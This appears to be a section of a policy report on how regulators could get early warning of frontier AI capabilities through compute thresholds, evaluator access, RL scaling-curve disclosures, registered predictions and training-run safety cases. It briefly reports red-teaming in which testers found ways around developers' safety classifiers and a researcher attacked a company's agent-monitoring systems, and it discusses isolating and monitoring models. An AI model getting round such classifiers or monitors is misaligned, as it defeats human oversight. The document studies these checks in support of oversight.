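The thresholds exclude almost all inference compute. Ord argued in his Forethought essay on governance that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would derail regulation based on training compute, because a trained model can become much more capable when it reasons for longer. The EU's guidelines cover part of the other case that worries him, in which a developer uses a model's long reasoning to train its successor. They count the compute used to generate the training data, but not the compute that customers or staff use to run a finished model.

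Regulators can partly work around this. The Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also change the thresholds and supplement them with benchmarks. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. But officials must already know about a model's capabilities to designate it on that basis, so this power helps them correct the list of regulated models but gives them little early warning.

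### Access by agreement

Some evaluators see more than the law requires developers to show them. In August 2024 the US AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Both institutes have examined non-public versions of the two companies' safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found ways around the classifiers and that the companies used these findings to strengthen them.

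The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The results became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. Government testers therefore knew about the model's abilities before the public did, but OpenAI had already finished or nearly finished training the version they tested.

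Once a model is on the market, the Code of Practice requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The required access doesn't include earlier checkpoints or training data, which evaluators would need to reconstruct an RL curve.

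Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that developers embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. It is not publicly clear whether either company will let these evaluators see training curves or tell a government what they find.

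METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best available guide to what outside evaluators can see. METR saw much of what a forecaster needs, including measures of RL, but could publish little of it. Charnock and colleagues describe two earlier arrangements. In one, METR read internal documents for a review of sabotage risk. In the other, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. Both arrangements concerned safeguards, not how quickly capabilities grow with compute.

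This kind of access depends on the developer's consent. A company can end it, narrow it or refuse to extend it to the project that matters most, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason not to press the company too hard. Even so, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold.

### Legal gaps, practical gaps and unknowns

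The table covers the main duties and agreements that could give officials or evaluators advance information.

| Source of information | RL compute | Performance against compute | Developer's expectations | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Only as part of the total | Only if the developer contests its classification | Only if the developer contests its classification | As early as before pre-training |
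| EU Code, Framework | Not required | Not required, but could support the forecast | Estimated dates for the next risk tier | Within weeks of notification |
| EU Code, Model Report | Not required separately | Scaling laws that suggest new methods | Plans for the next six months | At market release |
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | Not required separately | Not required | Planned training runs | Before or during training |
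| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Quarterly, on internal use |
| Testing by CAISI and the UK institute | Not in public descriptions | Not in public descriptions | Not in public descriptions | Before release |
| METR's access at Anthropic, 2026 | Some measures of RL | Unclear | Unclear | While the models were in internal use |

The clearest legal gap is in the United States, where no law in force gives officials a right to advance notice of a large training run. The state laws cover how a company manages the risks of its existing models. In the EU, the main legal doubt is about models that a company never puts on the market, and this doubt matters more as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

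For models to be sold in Europe, the Commission can require a developer to produce any additional information needed to show that it has met its duties, according to Mondaq, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. A signatory has to justify its forecast of the next risk tier, so the Commission could reasonably ask for the scaling curve behind the forecast, with compute in FLOP and RL compute counted separately. The difficulty is more practical, because the Commission would need staff who know which curve to ask for and can tell whether the developer has chosen a flattering one.

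Outsiders can't judge how well the forecasts in the Code work, because developers submit the full Frameworks in confidence and can remove commercially sensitive material from the public summaries. The estimates could be careful probability distributions based on a company's own RL curves, or a statement that the next tier is likely within two years. When OpenAI warned in August 2026 about Astra's cyber capability, the AI Office may have had a forecast of it for months, or may have learned of it from the announcement.

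## Which disclosures would restore the warning, and at what cost

A developer could fit most of what forecasters need onto half a page without describing how it trains its models. For example, a developer might report to a regulator on 1 February about the RL run it has just finished and the one it plans next.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 300 tasks of breaking into simulated company networks, one attempt at each |
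| Last run | 20% before RL, 30% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 60% at the end (10²⁵ FLOP) |
| Fitted curve | Ceiling of 80% (range 75% to 85%), midpoint at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exponent of 1 |
| Next run | 10²⁶ FLOP of RL over 100 days from 1 March; staff access from 15 June |
| Developer's prediction | 80% (range 74% to 86%), partly because of new training tasks |

The regulator worries about any model that scores 75% on this test. It puts the planned compute into the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their RL runs:

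R = 0.20 + (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 + 5 × 10²⁴ / 10²⁶) ≈ 0.77

The same curve passes the 75% threshold at 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer uses compute at a steady rate, the model will reach that point around 25 April. That gives the regulator 12 weeks before any version of the model crosses the threshold, and four and a half months before staff start using the finished one. If the ceiling is moved to either end of its range and the curve still passes through the last run's 60%, the forecast becomes 73% or 81%, so the model is likely but not certain to cross the threshold. A realistic range would be wider, because published tests support RL forecasts only up to two or three times the compute already used.

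The next table shows what happens to the regulator's own calculation if the developer leaves out one item and keeps the rest.

| Omitted item | What the regulator can still calculate |
|---|---|
| Developer's prediction | 77%, without knowing that new training tasks may raise it |
| Range for the ceiling | 77%, without knowing how far off that may be |
| All the fitted values | Anything from about 61% to 90% |
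| FLOP values, if ratios remain | Still 77%, but not how many more tenfold increases the developer can afford |
| Size of the next run | A score for every possible size, but not which one to expect |
| Dates | 77%, but not how long there is to prepare |
| Name of the test | A rise from 60% to 77% in an unknown skill |

The fitted values matter most for forecasting the score. Without them, the regulator has only two results from the last run and must guess the shape of the curve. An S-curve with an exponent of 2 fits both results and levels off at 61%, while a straight line on a logarithmic axis reaches 90%. Absolute compute matters less, since the forecast for the next run depends only on ratios of compute.

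### Relative and absolute compute

Ratios also reveal less to rivals than any other number a developer could publish. If a developer says its next run will be ten times the size of the last, rivals learn that it expects RL to keep producing gains at that scale, but not what the run costs or how it works. OpenAI has published ratios for GPT-4, o1 and o3, so it evidently found this much disclosure acceptable. Outsiders have to take a ratio on trust, but an auditor could check it against the developer's records of its computing jobs.

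If developers disclosed absolute RL compute, a forecaster could also compare them and work out how far RL can grow before it uses as much compute as pre-training. With a figure for o3, forecasters could have told whether that point was six or fifteen months away. But rivals would learn how efficient the developer's recipe is.

Microsoft recently provided an example from pre-training. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company trained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, which comes to about 14.6 million chip-hours. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that the model outperformed the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute, according to IT之家's *在 OpenAI 擅长的领域打败 OpenAI*. If he was right, OpenAI's run was equivalent to about 58 million GB200 chip-hours. A developer that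 publishes its compute may therefore expose a competitor's as well, because anyone who knows the ratio between the two can calculate the other figure.

OpenAI's engineers would learn from Suleyman's claim that a much cheaper training recipe exists, but not what it is. That may still be enough to make a company search harder for it. Suleyman said that Microsoft had made the comparison in confidence, which suggests that companies regard such figures as sensitive.

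Officials can partly check an absolute figure for RL compute by counting chips. A cluster of 16,000 chips can't supply more than 384,000 chip-hours a day, so any higher claim is false. Understatement is harder to catch, because a developer can attribute some of its RL compute to experiments or to serving customers. A regulator could make understatement more difficult by asking the developer to account for all its chip time at once.

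*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this. Its 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research include how a company divides its compute among research activities. The paper suggests that governments collect this metric and several others confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company but could hide a large increase at one of them. Suppose five developers use equal amounts of RL compute and one increases its own tenfold. The total rises 2.8-fold, the same as if all five had increased theirs 2.8-fold.

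Compute figures of either kind can miss progress that comes from better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a regulator watching only compute would have seen nothing unusual. Chan and colleagues therefore also want to track compute efficiency, measured as the yearly percentage drop in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the developer in the example found a recipe that reached every score with 60% less compute, the midpoint would fall from 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would score 70% instead of 60%.

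Any of these reports would need an agreed definition of RL compute, which should include abandoned runs and the specialist models used to train the final one. The reports should give both FLOP and chip-hours, since the two measures gave quite different results for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### The test and the fitted curve

Naming a public test reveals little to rivals, though naming a private one may show them what the developer is working towards. The greater danger is that the developer will choose a test that makes its results look good, or will train on very similar problems. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the test itself and keeping some tasks secret. The test would also need enough tasks, because with 300 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone can move a score of 77% by almost five points either way, more than the gap between the forecast and the threshold in the example.

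In its essay on inference charts, Forethought recommends that developers show a model's results at several levels of inference compute, alongside results for brute force and for people. A developer that only wants to show progress over its previous model should at least test both models at some of the same levels. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the new model is better or just reasoned for longer.

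The fitted ceiling is more commercially sensitive than the test, because rivals can learn from it where a method will stop yielding gains. But the number is of limited use without the recipe. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted varied even among versions of one recipe, so a rival that saw only a ceiling of 0.65 couldn't tell which of its own runs the number applied to. A developer can therefore keep most of its advantage if it discloses the curve but not the recipe.

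A developer can easily manipulate a curve by fitting it to the least alarming run or by choosing how much of the early data to leave out, which can shift the fitted ceiling considerably. A regulator could set the fitting rules in advance and require the score and compute of every saved checkpoint from the final run, so that others can repeat the fit, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the Chinchilla scaling law.

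### OpenAI's pre-training losses

In November 2026 OpenAI decided that one such disclosure was worth making. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model, at about 0.76, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

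Pachocki acknowledges that the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before they first use them, and on a loss that none of them will go below until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

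OpenAI's perplexity chart would have given no warning of reasoning models. Zvi Mowshowitz lists its data points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forecaster with only this chart would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress during the years when RL transformed its models. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning. Showing those gains would require an RL curve as well, which OpenAI did not include.

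Some other objections concern the pre-training numbers. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says much the same, so governments can use his range of 0.68 to 0.70 to judge when to be alert but not what to prepare for. Ord worried that the chart's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

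Companies' losses are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. A loss of 0.8 per token equals 0.29 bits per byte of text if the average token covers four bytes, and 0.38 if it covers three. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses OpenAI's tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data. With OpenAI's permission, it reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies would need to report bits per byte and find other test data. Microsoft's result also confirms only its own model's performance, since checking OpenAI's numbers would require access to OpenAI's models.

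Microsoft's response is also relevant to the fear that disclosure makes companies race. It published a figure of its own, which suggests that disclosure can spread in the same way as secrecy. Companies that sell shares may also face legal obstacles to disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was in a legally required quiet period until 14 December after its stock-market listing, and publishing a figure that its prospectus had omitted could expose it to lawsuits. A confidential report to a regulator would probably carry less of that risk.

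### Predictions registered before a run

A developer registers a prediction by recording a model's expected score before training it, in a form the developer can't change later. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-4, but it published its forecasts only with the finished model. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training later large models, and hoped other developers would too.

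There is little public sign that OpenAI kept to this plan. Its launch posts for o1 and o3 report results but no earlier forecasts, and no other major developer seems to have published numerical predictions of a model's capabilities before training it. The closest recent example is Pachocki's expectation, published in advance, of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. It would be hard to prove wrong because it specifies no capability or test. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, but only officials see the full estimates.

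Developers do make more specific forecasts in private. METR's summary of its work at Anthropic, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the data METR saw. Anthropic could therefore register some of these forecasts with little extra work.

Outsiders can check a registered prediction without access to the training data, an advantage it has over every other disclosure discussed here. Once the developer releases the model, anyone can run the test and compare the score with the prediction. After several models, they can also judge how reliable the forecaster is. If a developer gives ranges that it says have an 80% chance of being right, about eight results in ten should fall inside them. If only three in ten do, regulators should treat its next range as much too narrow. A developer might predict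 low scores to avoid scrutiny, but people would notice if its predictions were repeatedly too low.

Predictions also reflect information that a fitted curve lacks. The developer in the example predicts 80%, three points above its own curve, because it has new training tasks. The regulator can see that the developer expects these tasks to help without knowing what they are.

If a developer publishes a prediction before a large training run, rivals could learn that the run is coming and what the developer expects to gain from it. To avoid this, the developer could give the prediction to a regulator and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, provided the developer first adds random characters to prevent guessing by trial and error. When the developer later publishes the prediction, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm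 that the text hasn't changed. The public gets no early warning this way, but it can later find out whether the warning the regulator received was accurate.

The regulator would have to keep a complete list of registered predictions. Otherwise a developer could register ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true. The public couldn't test a model that the developer never releases, so an evaluator with access would have to run the test.

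### Safety cases for training runs

Developers could include such predictions in the structured safety documentation that OpenAI has proposed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce this documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally it would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training, and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those industries' safety cases.

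According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document should cover how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it from outside systems and monitors it. A colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

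This account includes no forecast of what the model will be able to do. That is a gap in the safety argument itself, because monitoring that can contain a model with a 60% success rate at breaking into networks may not contain one with an 80% rate. If the developer added a predicted range for each dangerous skill, a score above the range would show that the safety case no longer applied to the model in training. The developer could then stop training and write a new safety case.

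Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, in which developers would update their reports on internal models whenever something invalidates the previous safety case. They warn that this could happen often, which might tempt companies to rush the reports.

A forecast is also useful only if someone acts on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI now report many measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has said at what values it would limit that work. Pachocki's later call for a shared limit partly addresses this, but he did not specify what the limit should be.

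### The gap between internal and public models

Before forecasters can predict the next model, they need to know how good the current ones are, including those that only a developer's staff can use. Charnock and colleagues ask for four kinds of information about the capabilities of internal models:

- how they relate to the developer's released models
- how they score on tests relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro
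- what share of the developer's internal inference compute they use, averaged over the previous month
- where, in broad terms, their capabilities differ from those of public models, such as a sudden improvement in hacking

The paper proposes disclosing benchmark scores and compute shares rather than scaling curves. Forecasters would learn how good a developer's current internal model is, but they would still have to extrapolate from earlier models to predict the next one. Even that would be a big improvement. Suppose public models gain 15 points a year on some index, and a developer's internal model is 10 points ahead of its best public one. Its staff would then be working with capabilities that the public would not see for about eight months.

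The more sensitive the item, the fewer people would see it. Auditors and regulators would learn first how a model relates to released ones, and the public would learn after a short delay. The public would see at most a summary or scaled version of the compute share, and the details would go in confidential reports. Benchmark scores need less protection because developers already publish them for released models. Charnock and colleagues include the broad comparison with public models among the four disclosures they would ask for first, because they think it offers a significant benefit with little downside for the company.

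Anthropic made a similar division when it let METR publish how much faster its models were improving but removed most of the evidence about why. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the causes are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap". His reasoning makes sense for details of a training method. It applies much less to scores on a public test, because a rival could learn from them that it has fallen behind but not how to catch up.

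A developer could still report misleading scores by testing an older internal model or by putting little effort into the test. Charnock and colleagues admit that such reports are hard to verify without access to the models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That may be too optimistic where a high score would bring new restrictions. But independent checks are possible. In May 2026 METR published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

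The tests may soon be less useful. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may already be close to the top of RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. If a public model scores 94% and an internal one 97%, the difference could hide a large gain in ability, so the developer would also need to report results on harder tasks.

In a 2024 essay for *Time*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, suggested a simpler trigger, under which developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model, even one still in development. This would remove most of the delay before the public hears of an internal capability, but the notice wouldn't come before the capability existed. They also called for published safety cases and protection for whistleblowers.

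### Notice of a method that scales better

A forecaster can go badly wrong by extending the scaling curve of a method the developer has stopped using. A one-line notice that a new method has replaced it would prevent this. A useful notice would also give the compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same score, at two or more scales.

In a hypothetical case, the old method needs four times as much compute as the new one to match its result in a small run. If the old method also needs four times as much to match a run ten times larger, the new method has cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and forecasters can correct for that once. If it needs ten times as much for the larger run, the new method's advantage is growing with scale and will keep growing as the developer uses more compute. The second result deserves a much more urgent response, even though the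 developer would report the same fourfold gain in the small run in both cases.

The fact that a new training method works is probably the most valuable thing to disclose for early warning, and the most dangerous to publish. Developers waste a lot of effort on ideas that don't work, so it helps them to know that a rival has found one that does. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 within months of o1's announcement, although OpenAI had said little about the method. The announcement may have shown DeepSeek what was possible, or DeepSeek may already have been close to the same result. It is therefore reasonable for developers to notify officials in confidence, as the EU's code already provides for some new scaling laws.

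Officials would have trouble checking this disclosure. A developer can make a discovery look bigger by comparing it with a poorly tuned version of the old method, or do the opposite to avoid attention. An evaluator would have to rerun both methods at a small scale, which would take some chips, or at least inspect the records of both. Noticing that a developer had failed to report a method at all would be even harder, since often only its own researchers would know. Bommasani and colleagues recommend both independent evaluation and clear legal protection for whistleblowers, as part of an approach they call "trust but verify". For this disclosure, protecting whistleblowers may matter more than evaluation.

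### Who could check the forecast

Publishing a forecast lets many people check its reasoning, but most of them can't check the data behind it. If the developer in the example published its half-page report, academics could refit the curve, dispute the ceiling and compare the plan with those of other companies. They couldn't tell whether the developer had used 10²⁵ FLOP, or whether it had left out an inconvenient run. An official or auditor with access to the company's records could check both, but if the report were confidential, only a small group could interpret it.

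The evidence can be hard to interpret, even for experts. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence METR saw. Outside experts couldn't help because of the redactions.

The sensible compromise is to divide the report between the public and the regulator. The developer could publish the name of the test, past scores, compute ratios and a hash of its prediction. It would give the regulator the absolute compute, the size and dates of the next run, the prediction itself and any notice of a new method. After the release, or after a fixed period if there is no release, it would publish the prediction and the score. Rivals would learn little about technique or timing from the public part, and researchers could use it to estimate the scaling curve. The regulator could compare its forecast with theirs.

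Many governments lack staff who could use the confidential part. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI listed the uneven spread of expertise among the obstacles when it proposed international technical standards in September 2026. The proposal includes having existing national AI safety institutes help develop common measures of progress towards self-improving AI. Each government would decide whether to write them into law, and OpenAI doesn't want them to become a licensing system or a mandatory check before release.

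Shared standards would let a small ministry rely on another country's analysis of the same half-page report. The arithmetic in the example takes a few minutes, but a regulator needs specialists to notice that a developer has chosen an easy test or fitted the curve to the wrong run. Registered predictions require the least expertise, because when the run ends an official only has to compare the predicted score with the actual one. If a developer's models keep exceeding its predictions, the official has good reason to send in specialists.
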